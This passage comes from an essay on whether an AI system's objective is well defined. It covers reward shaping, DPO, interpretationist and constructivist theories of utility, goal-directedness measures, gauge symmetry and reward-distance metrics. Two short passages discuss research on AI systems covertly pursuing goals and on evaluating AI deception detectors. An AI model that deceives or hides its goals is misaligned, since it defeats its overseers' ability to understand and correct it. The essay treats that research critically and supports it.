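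Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this freedom into a training method. Solving the formula for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would take far too much computation, because it means summing over every possible response. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out whenever two responses to the same prompt are compared. The remaining formula for people's preferences contains only the probabilities given by the language model and the reference model. Engineers can adjust the language model directly until the formula fits people's judgements, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that this worked at least as well as the standard method.

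Requiring Z(x) to equal 1 in effect selects one reward function from each class of equivalent ones. In the example, the rewards of 3 and 1 become about 0.76 and −1.24. The gap is still 2, but the weaker response now has a negative reward. The negative sign comes from measuring each response against the reference model, and nothing about people's preferences makes it correct.

The same trick works over many steps. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) drops the reference model and instead rewards the language model for keeping its responses varied. It again finds exactly one reward in each class that is a multiple of the log-probability of the response. For agents that act in an environment and also earn a bonus for keeping their actions random, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives all the rewards that fit a policy. Each is λ times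 the log-probability of the action, where λ is now the weight of that bonus, plus a potential-shaping term, here averaged over the possible next states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that in much more general environments, including ones with continuous states and actions, shaping is still the only change to the reward that leaves the policy the same, apart from changes to events that have probability zero.

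When the potentials are set to zero, the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) identifies this as the simplest reward that fits. In the two-route task, an agent with λ at 1 goes through B about 90% of the time. Its log-probability rewards are −0.11 for going to B, −2.31 for going straight to the end and 0 for finishing from B, and they produce exactly the same behaviour as the original rewards of 0, 5 and 8. Described this way, the agent's objective is to do what it already does.

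## The view that an objective is a summary of behaviour

The objective "do what you already do" predicts the agent's choices between the two routes exactly as well as the rewards its designers wrote, even though it hardly seems like an objective. Constructivists about utility hold that utilities and probabilities only summarise a pattern of preferences or choices, so any two descriptions that yield the same pattern are equivalent. On this view, asking which one the agent "really" has is like asking whether a room is really 21 feet or 7 yards long.

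People usually say that someone picks tea over coffee because they want it more. Constructivists start from the choices instead. To them, "tea has the higher utility" is a compact way of saying that the person would pick tea over coffee and over various gambles. Twenty outcomes make 190 pairs and an unlimited number of lotteries, but if the agent's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, twenty numbers are enough to summarise its preferences over all of them.

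Preferences in this sense are dispositions, including dispositions about choices nobody has offered yet. The engineers' disagreement about the dock and the painted lane was therefore real by constructivist standards, because the robot is already disposed to do one thing or another if someone repaints the lane. But constructivists deny that any difference remains once all the dispositions are the same.

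### From shopping to definitions

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson gave the view its economic form, known as revealed preference. He wanted a theory of consumers based on prices and purchases, not on satisfaction, which nobody knew how to measure. If a shopper buys a basket of apples when a basket of pears would have cost no more, the shopper has revealed a preference for the apples. The theory requires only that the shopper be consistent and not buy the pears on a day when the apples would have cost no more.

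In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to beliefs. Their theorem takes the odds of each lottery as given, whereas Savage's starts from preferences among bets on uncertain events and derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities. Philosophers call such results representation theorems because they show when numbers can represent an agent's preferences. One can then define an agent's utilities as whatever numbers the theorem assigns to it.

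Meacham and Weisberg (2011) reject this definition in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, but they list its attractions. It frees decision theory from vague everyday notions of desire, gives utilities some empirical respectability by tying them to preferences, and justifies giving utilities numerical values. For AI systems, it also has the advantage of not requiring a theory of how the system works inside, so the same definition covers a thermostat, a neural network and a company.

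This view also explains why the zero and the unit of utility are conventional. If utilities only restate preferences, and no preference corresponds to a zero, then no choice of zero is correct or incorrect. Someone who thinks utilities measure an inner quantity can't rule out a natural zero so easily.

### Objections to the definition

A representation can fit a system's behaviour without being true of the system. Meacham and Weisberg remark that one can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it one. A constructivist can reasonably reply that the comparison holds only for a narrow range of behaviour, and fails when someone asks the machine for directions to the station.

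In their second, harder case, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now attaches a high utility to putting Irene Adler in danger, but he still acts to keep her safe. Because the theorem derives utilities from preferences alone, it assigns him his old utilities even though he no longer has them.

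A constructivist has to say that the story is impossible, because if Holmes would protect Adler under all circumstances, there is nothing for his wish to harm her to consist in. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this reply and point out that it assumes the link between utility and preference that the theorem was meant to supply. They are right that the definition can't be used to justify itself. But the story also assumes that someone can have a desire that is reflected in none of their dispositions. If the blow also changed what Holmes daydreams about or how he reacts to news of Adler, then some of his dispositions did change, and a summary that covered them would reflect the change.

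The main argument in the paper is a dilemma. The first possibility is that the definition makes an empirical claim that the theorem's numbers describe desires people actually have. People would then have to meet the theorem's conditions, and psychologists have repeatedly found that they don't. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although both trips save $10. Claiming only that people approximately maximise expected utility doesn't help much, because rivals such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory approximate their behaviour better.

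If the definition is instead a stipulation, no experiment can refute it, but most people have no utilities in the stipulated sense, and anyone who does have them maximises them automatically. One can save the theory by counting every impulse, bias and habit as part of utility, but then utility is only "the residue of preference once belief is factored out".

The complaint about stipulation also applies to AI systems, although the evidence about people does not, since some AI systems may be much more orderly. Suppose the warehouse robot drops one parcel in fifty. If its objective is an exact summary of its behaviour, the objective includes the drops, and we cannot say that the robot is trying to deliver all fifty parcels and sometimes fails. An engineer needs to be able to say this when deciding whether to change the reward or repair the gripper.

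### The best interpretation

Interpretationists also hold that objectives are patterns in behaviour, but they don't require the behaviour to fit an objective exactly. On their view, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it, together with suitable beliefs, is the best way to predict and make sense of what it does. The philosophers Daniel Dennett, Donald Davidson and David Lewis each developed a version of this view.

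Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system such as a chess program will do. One can trace the electric currents (the physical stance), read the code (the design stance), or treat the program as an agent that wants to win and expect the moves such an agent would make (the intentional stance). Hardly anyone could predict the next move from the currents, but any decent chess player can try the intentional stance. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationism, as this kind of view is called, requires only patterns in the system's behaviour as a whole, not anything in particular inside it.

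The summary has to include beliefs as well as goals, because which goals an action promotes depends on what else is true. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein describe a system's desires as the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs as whatever has to be true for the actions to promote those goals. If the robot waits at a closed dock door every evening at six, we might say it wants to deliver its parcels and believes the door is about to open.

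How much the view can explain depends on what "best" means. According to Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's paper on what ChatGPT wants looks for the attribution that scores highest on a combination of predictive accuracy, precision and tractability. A complete table of the robot's reactions to every situation would be accurate and precise, but nobody could use it. "The robot wants things to go well" is easy to use but rules out almost nothing. "The robot wants to get parcels to the dock" is wrong about one parcel in fifty but still scores better overall than either. This gives the interpretationist a reason to call the dropped parcel a mistake, which the exact summary did not provide.

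An attributed objective also has to explain the behaviour better than rival hypotheses do, which researchers can forget when a rich interpretation fits. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempts to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many people took this for language. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between trainers and another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without noticing. In one "sentence" of 16 signs, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. The hypothesis that he kept signing until food arrived predicted this at least as well as the hypothesis that he was composing sentences. Summerfield and colleagues see a similar weakness in much of the research on whether AI systems covertly pursue goals of their own.

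Two accounts of a system's objective can seem to fit its behaviour equally well only because nobody has run a test that would distinguish them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to form a false belief, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, the second, simpler explanation looks better. Researchers can run similar tests on a language model by changing the prompt to alter what the model is likely to believe. But Smith and colleagues warn that in the worst case the beliefs and goals of current models may be underdetermined.

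If two attributions remained tied after every possible test, an interpretationist would say that no further fact settles which is correct. Davidson accepted this and compared it to utility. In the 1970s he observed that if the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how much someone values three options, then so do −17, −2 and 13, and nobody thinks a further fact makes one set the right one. Lewis, who also took beliefs and desires to be inner states with typical causes and effects, was less willing to accept such ties. He wrote that if all the known constraints allowed two perfect interpretations of a person, this would show that we had not yet found all the constraints.

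Davidson is surely right about the numbers, which differ only by a positive affine transformation. Other ties are more of a problem. Suppose one account of a language model's aims predicts its answers slightly better and another is much shorter. Which is better depends on how much accuracy we would give up for brevity, and no fact about the model determines that. Some of what an interpretationist reports as the model's objective may therefore come from the interpreter's priorities.

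Many philosophers would say that even if one objective clearly summarises a system's behaviour best, that doesn't show the system wants anything. David Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* avoids this dispute by speaking of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted in the right way. Most philosophers deny that this is enough for belief, as Chalmers acknowledges in a passage quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025). The difference between desires and quasi-desires doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what a model will do next.

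### Goals that fit anything

The standard objection to all of these views is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, every system perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to the exact course of events it brings about and 0 to every other. Even the man with circular holiday preferences can have a utility function if we describe his options finely enough. We can count "Rome when the alternative was the mountains" and "Rome when the alternative was staying at home" as different outcomes, and split the other two options in the same way. Each outcome then occurs in only one comparison, so no circle can form.

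The solution is to decide in advance what the utility function may depend on. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this restriction to define a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It quantifies Dennett's idea by measuring how much better one can predict a system by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or its right at even odds. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Let getting the cheese have utility 1 and missing it −1. For each level of success that a mouse could achieve, one finds the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other way, so as not to assume more than the goal requires. In this task, those policies have the same form as the Boltzmann-rational ones described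 earlier, where β sets how reliable the agent is. One then chooses the β that best predicts the actual mouse:

score = max over β of the expected value of [log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)]

Here π_β(a | s) is the probability that the policy with that β assigns to the mouse's action, and n is the number of actions available. When a task involves several decisions, their terms are summed.

The best β for this mouse is log 2, which gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 80%. The expected log-probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that goes left every time, wherever the cheese is, scores 0.

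Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β halves to compensate. If β were fixed at 1, the choice of unit would matter. The goal of getting cheese would then predict the always-successful mouse's behaviour much better with utilities of 2 and −2 than with 1 and −1, even though the mouse and the cheese are the same. Adding a constant to the utilities or applying potential shaping doesn't change the score either.

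Because β can be negative, the score is also unchanged if one multiplies the utilities by a negative number, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not allow. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time therefore scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it, the same as the mouse that runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score measures how unlikely a system's performance is to be an accident, and they mention that one could make the score negative for any system that does worse than chance. Without that change, the score alone doesn't show whether a mouse seeks cheese or avoids it, which is surely the first thing to find out about its objective. The sign of the best β does show this.

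The measure avoids triviality only if someone chooses the variables well. If the utility function may depend on the mouse's own movements, every deterministic policy, including always going left, gets the maximum score for some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. The rewards made of log-probabilities have the same defect, because they describe an agent's goal in terms of its own actions and so fit any agent. The paper mentions another remedy, penalising complicated utility functions, but does not pursue it.

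The goal that fits best can also differ from the one the designers wrote. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge, widened the rewarded region from one square to four, and computed an optimal policy each time. The score for the written reward fell as the goal became easier, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the policy led to the nearest rewarded squares and so looked like the policy of an agent that wanted only those.

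An interpretationist who knew only these runs might have to agree that the agent wants only the nearest squares. Starting the agent elsewhere could easily change that conclusion, because the score depends on which states a system visits. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment.

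### Agency relative to a frame

The choice of variables is one of several that an observer has to make. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a frame made up of four commitments:

- a boundary between the system and its surroundings
- a reference object, such as a set of causal variables, for deciding whether the system is the source of its own actions
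- a principle for picking out meaningful pursuit of a goal
- a choice of which changes in behaviour count as adapting

They motivate the third commitment with a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. One can describe the thermostat as having that temperature as its goal, and one can also describe a rock as having the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. No observation of the rock refutes this description. Rejecting it requires a principle that doesn't come from observation, such as a preference for simple explanations, maximum entropy, or Dennett's test of whether talk of goals is useful.

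The boundary matters just as much for language models. The same network may play a helpful assistant in one conversation and a villain in the next, and the best summary of the network's behaviour need not resemble the best summary of either character's. Chalmers draws the boundary around a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than around the abstract model or the hardware. Berger and Dung discuss researchers who attribute beliefs and desires only to the characters, not to the network that produces them. The claim that "the model values honesty" is incomplete until one says whether it is about the network, a character, or the virtual entity in a particular conversation.

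In a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reply that the frame-dependent view makes agency a property of perspective and not of the system, and therefore not an objective feature. But a property can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. A train's speed depends on the frame, yet it is an objective fact that the train is moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track.

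But Abel and colleagues have not yet justified the full comparison with physics. Physicists have exact rules for converting speeds from one frame to another, and they know what stays the same in all frames. Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of their frames to later work, so nobody can yet say which facts about a system's goals would stay the same in all of them. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary while suggesting that we might choose the frame that predicts best. If some frames predict much better than others, the choice between them is not arbitrary in the way that the choice between feet and yards is.

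Kagan and colleagues instead look at how a system processes information. They propose that a system is an agent only if its own earlier activity can change the rules by which it transforms its inputs. A simple thermostat can't change its rules this way, so it fails the test. Yet the test also seems to need a frame. Goldstein and Levinstein note that a chatbot's weights stay frozen while people use it, so the network on its own follows fixed rules. But if we count the conversation so far as part of the system, the way it responds changes with every exchange.

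### Whether a summary can explain

If "the robot wants to get parcels to the dock" only summarises what the robot does, it seems unable to explain why the robot does it. Molière mocked a similar explanation in a play where a student doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

Constructivists can reply that a good summary covers far more than the behaviour being explained, whereas "dormitive virtue" connects sleep only with more sleep. Kepler's laws summarise how planets move without giving a cause, yet they help us understand why Mars is where it is tonight. Similarly, the robot's goal connects its detour around a spilled box with its wait at the closed door, and lets us infer that the robot would have gone elsewhere if the dock had been elsewhere.

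Meacham and Weisberg object more specifically that psychologists explain some choices by citing impulses and habits that interfere with people's desires. Such interference is possible only if the desire is distinct from the resulting behaviour. An interpretationist can partly accommodate this, since the best interpretation may include both a goal and the things that interfere with it.

They also argue that the strength of people's beliefs, and not just their order, helps to explain what they do. People take longer to decide which of two almost equally absurd claims to bet on than to choose between an absurd claim and 2 + 2 = 4. A constructivist can count the hesitation as behaviour and include it in the summary. The more kinds of behaviour a summary covers, the more of its numbers that behaviour constrains, which is also the advantage of noisy comparisons over noiseless ones.

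However, there is no obvious limit to what counts as behaviour. One could include a network's internal activity, and MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply their measure to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input. But a summary of everything that happens inside a system is hard to distinguish from an account of the inner states that cause its behaviour. Some philosophers still want to give priority to behaviour. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that the current tools for reading a network's internal representations have problems when researchers use them to identify beliefs, desires and intentions.

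A summary of a system's outward behaviour is not enough for someone who wants to change the system, though. An engineer can use it to predict that the robot will follow the lane into the car park, but not to work out which part of the network to alter, because two robots with exactly the same dispositions may need different repairs.

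## The view that only what all equivalent descriptions share is real

Structural realists about utility hold that utilities and probabilities represent real inner states, but only through the structure that equivalent representations share. On this view, an engineer who wants to repair a robot has to assume that something inside it produces its behaviour, but not that every number in a description of its objective corresponds to something real. For example, if a model's utilities for three outcomes can be written as 4, 2 and 0, they can equally be written as 14, 12 and 10. For a structural realist, the model really is in some state that puts the second outcome halfway between the other two, but nothing in the model corresponds to the 4 or the 14.

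Structural realists believe in inner states as well as preferences, so they need a stronger argument than constructivists do for calling the zero of utility a convention. They have to explain why a quantity that differs between equally good descriptions is probably not real. Physicists have long argued this way about their own quantities.

### Absolute velocity and the electric potential

Isaac Newton believed that every body has an absolute velocity, a velocity through space itself and not just relative to other bodies. Suppose our universe obeys Newton's laws of motion and gravity, and a second universe is exactly like ours except that everything in it moves 5 miles per hour faster in one direction. The masses of the bodies, the distances between them and their accelerations are the same in both universes at every moment. Newton's laws concern only these quantities, so the second universe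 obeys them too.

Roughly, a symmetry of a set of laws is a change that turns every situation the laws allow into another situation they allow. Adding the same velocity to everything is a symmetry of Newton's laws, and so is moving everything three feet to the right. Distances and relative velocities are invariant under both changes, but adding a velocity changes absolute velocity. Hall and Murgueitio Ramírez (2024), in *Symmetries and Representation*, point out that the inside of a train cabin is the same whether the train is standing in the station or moving uniformly.

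Electric potential, measured in volts, is a similar case. The force on a stationary charge depends only on the electric field, which is how steeply the potential changes from place to place. Adding 100 volts everywhere doesn't change the field. A lamp connected to a battery is equally bright whether the terminals are at 0 and 9 volts or at 100 and 109.

Physicists treat the two sets of voltages as two descriptions of one situation. This is gauge redundancy. In *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries*, Read and Møller-Nielsen define it as several models of a theory representing the same possible world, where a model is one complete mathematical description that the theory allows. Hall and Murgueitio Ramírez compare such models to two maps of the same city in different colours.

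### From symmetry to reality

Most physicists and philosophers now deny that absolute velocity exists. Dasgupta (2016), in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion (Twice Over)*, reconstructs their reasoning in four steps:

1. Certain laws are the complete laws of motion of our world.
2. Some feature varies under the symmetries of those laws.
3. Therefore, nobody can detect the feature.
4. Therefore, the feature is not real.

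The third step needs support, because someone might one day build a device that measures absolute velocity. Dasgupta gives an argument that goes back to the philosopher John Roberts. Suppose a device displays "at rest" when we present it with a body at absolute rest. If everything in that universe were instead moving 5 miles per hour faster in the same direction, the body would be moving, but the parts of the screen would have the same positions relative to one another, so the screen would still display "at rest". The altered universe also obeys Newton's laws, so those laws make the device give the wrong answer there. The same reasoning applies to any other device.

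Dasgupta gets from the third step to the fourth by using a version of Ockham's razor, the principle that, other things being equal, we should prefer theories without undetectable structure. Structure is undetectable in this sense if the laws make it impossible for it to affect our senses. Absolute velocity is undetectable, but electrons are not, because they can affect our senses through instruments even though nobody can see them with the naked eye.

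The inference from symmetry to reality holds only other things being equal, so Newton could reasonably believe in absolute velocity while knowing that it was undetectable. The surface of the water in a spinning bucket is curved even when the water is turning together with the bucket. Newton inferred that acceleration can't just be relative to other bodies. The only rival theory he knew allowed only relative motion, so it couldn't explain the curved surface. Mathematicians later described a structure for space and time, Galilean spacetime, in which bodies have an absolute acceleration but no absolute velocity. The inference became a good one only when this alternative was available.

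Read and Møller-Nielsen add that the laws alone don't make absolute velocity undetectable. We also have to assume that people's minds don't register it directly, for example as a reading in the corner of their visual field. This assumption is safe, but it comes from our general knowledge of the world, not from Newton's equations.

The inference applies to utility fairly directly. The rule that the agent takes the option with the highest expected utility replaces the laws of motion, and a positive affine transformation, which changes the zero and the unit, replaces the 5 miles per hour. An alternative theory is also available, because von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to state everything in terms of preferences over lotteries. The inference is weakest at its first step, which requires the laws to be complete. If an agent's utilities also affected how long it took to decide or how many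 mistakes it made, expected utility would not be the whole law, and the zero or the unit might be detectable.

### What counts as a symmetry

The inference also depends on what a symmetry is, and the rough definition above is much too broad. *Symmetry and Equivalence* (Belot 2013) combines two claims that many philosophers seem to accept. One is that a theory's symmetries are all the transformations that turn solutions of its equations into solutions. The other is that two solutions represent the same physical situations exactly when a symmetry connects them.

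Newton's equations have one solution with a single particle at rest and another with ten particles in motion. A transformation that swaps these two and leaves every other solution alone turns solutions into solutions, so it is a symmetry according to the first claim. By the second claim, a universe with one particle at rest is then the same as a universe with ten moving particles. The same argument applies to any two solutions of any theory, so the two claims together imply that all solutions of a theory are equivalent and that no theory can distinguish between the situations it describes.

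Belot argues that none of the standard, stricter mathematical definitions solves the problem. Under one of them, a symmetry connects a weight hanging still on a spring with the same weight bouncing up and down. Adding one solution of the heat equation to all the others also counts as a symmetry, so a metal bar at an even temperature would be equivalent to a bar with heat flowing along it. A definition based on energy avoids some of these results but treats a planet's circular orbit as equivalent to a long, thin one. It also excludes the case we started with, because adding a velocity to everything changes the kinetic energy.

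Dasgupta answers that a symmetry must preserve both the laws and how things appear to observers. Swapping one particle for ten fails the second condition. A list of physical quantities that every symmetry must preserve, such as distances, could not easily replace the condition about observers, because we often find out which quantities belong on the list by reasoning about symmetries. In the nineteenth century, nearly everyone would have included the distance between two objects. But in special relativity, distance varies under the symmetries of the laws, so physicists who had insisted on preserving it would never have recognised those symmetries.

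Read and Møller-Nielsen describe the drawbacks of this solution. If a symmetry by definition leaves all appearances the same, then the advice to drop whatever varies under symmetries is just the advice to drop whatever nobody can detect. The solution also doesn't explain how physicists learn about the world from symmetries they define mathematically. Read and Møller-Nielsen prefer to keep many mathematical definitions and to show, case by case, that the models a given symmetry connects are indistinguishable.

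Fletcher (2018), in *On Surplus Structure Arguments*, raises a different objection to Dasgupta. Suppose someone reports that their only firecracker went off at a particular point p of spacetime. If this counts as an observation, then no transformation that moves p can be a symmetry, and we lose the symmetries we wanted. To rule out such reports, we already have to assume something about what is observable, and what is observable depends on our theory of the world. Fletcher concludes that we have to adjust our judgements about symmetry and observability to each other over time.

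I think the inference is still usable after this debate, but it supports less than it first appears to. To conclude that a difference is unreal, we need more than a formula. We also have to show that the difference never affects anything we could observe, and say what counts as observing.

### Rewriting a theory or keeping its terms

Physicists who agree that a difference is unreal must still decide what to do with a theory that contains it. Dewar (2019), in *Sophistication about Symmetries*, distinguishes two options. Reduction rewrites the theory using only invariant quantities. Sophistication keeps the old terms but redefines the theory's models so that those related by a symmetry have exactly the same structure.

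Dewar's simplest example is a world that contains only gloves, each left-handed or right-handed. If we swap the labels "left" and "right" throughout, nothing important changes. A reduced theory drops the labels and keeps only the relation of congruence, which holds between two gloves of the same hand. A sophisticated theory still has two kinds of glove, but there is no fact about which kind in one world is the same as which kind in another.

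A reduced theory has to assume some facts that the original theory explains. In the original theory, the definition of congruence implies that if one glove is congruent with a second, the second is congruent with the first. The reduced theory has no such definition, so it must add this fact as a law. Similarly, a theory of static electricity that mentions only the electric field needs an extra law that the field has no circulation, whereas in the theory with potentials this is a mathematical truth about slopes. Reduction can also be hard to carry out. For example, knowing the electromagnetic field everywhere in a region with a hole is not always enough to determine every invariant quantity.

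The sophisticated version of the electrical theory keeps potentials but measures them on a line with no marked zero. This preserves the explanation. We can always do something similar by just declaring that models related by a symmetry have the same structure, though Dewar admits that this may seem too easy. Read and Møller-Nielsen would add that a symmetry gives us only a motive to treat two models as the same, and that we are not entitled to do so until we have a clear account of the reality they both describe.

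A reduced description of an agent's utilities lists only its preferences over lotteries, or the ratios of differences between its utilities. A sophisticated description keeps the utilities but places them on a line with no marked zero and no unit. The sophisticated description seems closer to what structural realists want, because it keeps utilities as something that could explain the preferences.

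### Rewards as a field

Potential shaping takes its name from physics, but for a long time the connection was only a loose comparison. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) made it exact in *Calculus on MDPs*. They represent a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a task in reinforcement learning, as a graph with a point for each state and an arrow for each possible step.

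If every point on a graph has a height, the gradient gives each arrow the difference in height between its two ends. Jenner and colleagues put the discount factor into this definition:

(grad Φ)(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the shaping term. The return along a trajectory then corresponds to a line integral, such as the total work done in carrying a load along a path. The work done against gravity depends only on the heights of the path's two ends, and physicists call forces with this property conservative. Jenner and colleagues call a reward function conservative if all endless trajectories from the same state have the same return. They prove that the conservative reward functions are exactly the shaping terms with bounded potentials.

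One can check whether a reward function has this property by comparing returns along short paths. Jenner and colleagues define a diamond as a pair of two-step paths with the same start and end. The curl of a reward function on a diamond is the return along one path minus the return along the other. A shaping term always has zero curl, because its return along either path is γ²Φ(end) − Φ(start).

The two-route task contains such a diamond if we count waiting at the end as a step that earns 0. One path goes from A to B to the end, and the other goes from A straight to the end and waits there. The original returns of 7.2 and 5 give a curl of 2.2, and so do the shaped returns of 5.2 and 3. Subtracting 10 from the reward for every step before the end changes the curl to −6.8, so it is not shaping.

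Zero curl on every diamond guarantees that a reward function is a shaping term only if the graph has enough diamonds, meaning that any two steps from the same state can meet again one step later. In such a graph, two reward functions with the same curl on every diamond can differ only by shaping, because their difference has zero curl. The curls then contain everything that the shaped versions of a reward have in common, so they are a reduced description in Dewar's sense. For the two-route task, that description is the single number 2.2.

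In a large warehouse, the reduced description would be an enormous list of comparisons between detours. The original reward function, 1 for each delivery and 0 for everything else, explains in one line why those comparisons fit together. The reduced description lacks that explanation, the same kind of loss Dewar found in physics, so engineers have a good reason to keep writing rewards even though much of what they write is redundant.

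The new framework also strengthened the converse that Ng and colleagues had proved, which assumes that any state might lead to any other. Engineers usually know that some transitions are impossible. For instance, a robot can't jump from one side of the warehouse to the other. Jenner and colleagues show that this knowledge often doesn't make other additions to the reward safe. As long as the system might have a separate action for reaching each possible next state, shaping remains the only addition that is safe in every environment that fits what the engineers know.

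Jenner and colleagues also compare reinforcement learning with Lagrangian mechanics, a way of stating the laws of motion in terms of whole paths:

| Physics | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Possible configurations of the system | States |
| Path the system follows | Optimal trajectory |
| Lagrangian | Reward function |
| Action | Return |
| Gauge transformation | Potential shaping |

The Lagrangian is a function of a system's configuration, its rate of change and the time. In physics, the action is the total of the Lagrangian along a path. A physical system follows a path where tiny changes leave the action the same. Physicists can take any function of configuration and time and add its rate of change over time to the Lagrangian. This changes the action only by an amount that depends on the two ends of the path, so the system still follows the same path.

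### Choosing one reward to stand for the class

Working with a whole class of equivalent reward functions is awkward, so researchers often use a rule to pick one member, called a canonical form. Physicists do the same when they fix a gauge, for example by defining the ground as 0 volts.

Jenner and colleagues choose the member whose divergence is zero in every state. The divergence compares the reward on steps out of a state with the reward on steps into it:

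divergence at s = (weighted rewards on steps out of s − γ × weighted rewards on steps into s) ÷ weight of s

They prove that, in a finite environment, every reward function splits in exactly one way into a part with zero divergence and a shaping term. Shaping changes only the shaping term, so all reward functions in the class share the same zero-divergence part. That part is itself a member of the class and has the lowest weighted sum of squared rewards in it.

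This definition requires a choice of weights. Jenner and colleagues warn that giving every step the same weight doesn't work for continuous states and actions, where "the same weight" depends on the coordinates used. They therefore leave the choice explicit. The table applies their rule to the two-route task with two sets of weights, keeping the potential of the end at 0, and adds two canonical forms from earlier.

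| Rule for choosing the reward | A to end | A to B | B to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards, no rule | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Zero divergence, equal weights | −0.78 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Zero divergence, direct route weighted ten times as heavily | −0.12 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| Best return from each state as its potential | −2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-probability of each action, with λ at 1 | −2.31 | −0.11 | 0 |

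All five rows belong to the same class, and in all of them the route through B beats the direct route by 2.2. Each rule gives the same result for every member of the class, so any of the rules can be used to test whether two reward functions differ only by shaping. But every individual number depends on the rule, and the step from A to B can earn a reward, a penalty or nothing. Using a canonical form replaces the choice of a reward function with the choice of a rule, so its numbers are no closer to the system's true rewards than the ones the designers wrote.

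### Distances between reward functions

Canonical forms are most useful for measuring how far apart two reward functions are. Comparing the numbers directly would give a large distance between the first and fourth rows of the table, although both describe the same task. Comparing trained policies instead is slow, and a poor result might come from the training rather than the reward.

In 2021 Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It puts both reward functions into canonical form by using the average reward of a random step from each state as that state's potential. It then measures the correlation ρ between the two results over a chosen distribution of steps:

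distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for reward functions that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites. In their main theorem, Gleave and colleagues proved that when the distance between two reward functions is small, a policy that is optimal for one loses little return under the other, provided that the chosen distribution covers the steps the optimal policies take. In experiments, the distance also predicted how well policies trained on learned reward functions would do.

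The random steps cause a problem because they can lead to any state. To find the canonical form for the warehouse, EPIC needs the reward for jumping from the loading dock to a distant shelf. A learned reward function was never trained on such jumps, so its values for them may be nonsense. Jenner and colleagues note that this can make the distances EPIC computes unreasonably high.

Wulfe and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the environment to draw more realistic steps. In simulated physical tasks, they found that DARD predicted better than EPIC how well policies trained on learned reward functions would perform. Jenner and colleagues object that DARD still uses some steps outside the data, and that its supposed canonical form can fall outside the original shaping class.

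The choice of weights affects the distances as well as the canonical forms. Suppose there is a single choice between outcomes A, B and C, with true rewards of 4, 2 and 0. One learned reward function gives 4, 4 and 0, which makes A and B equal, and another gives 4, 0 and 0, which makes B and C equal. With only one choice to make, the canonical form just shifts all the rewards by a constant, and the EPIC distance depends only on the correlation.

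| Weights on A, B and C | Distance from the truth to 4, 4, 0 | Distance from the truth to 4, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 0.22 | 0.39 |

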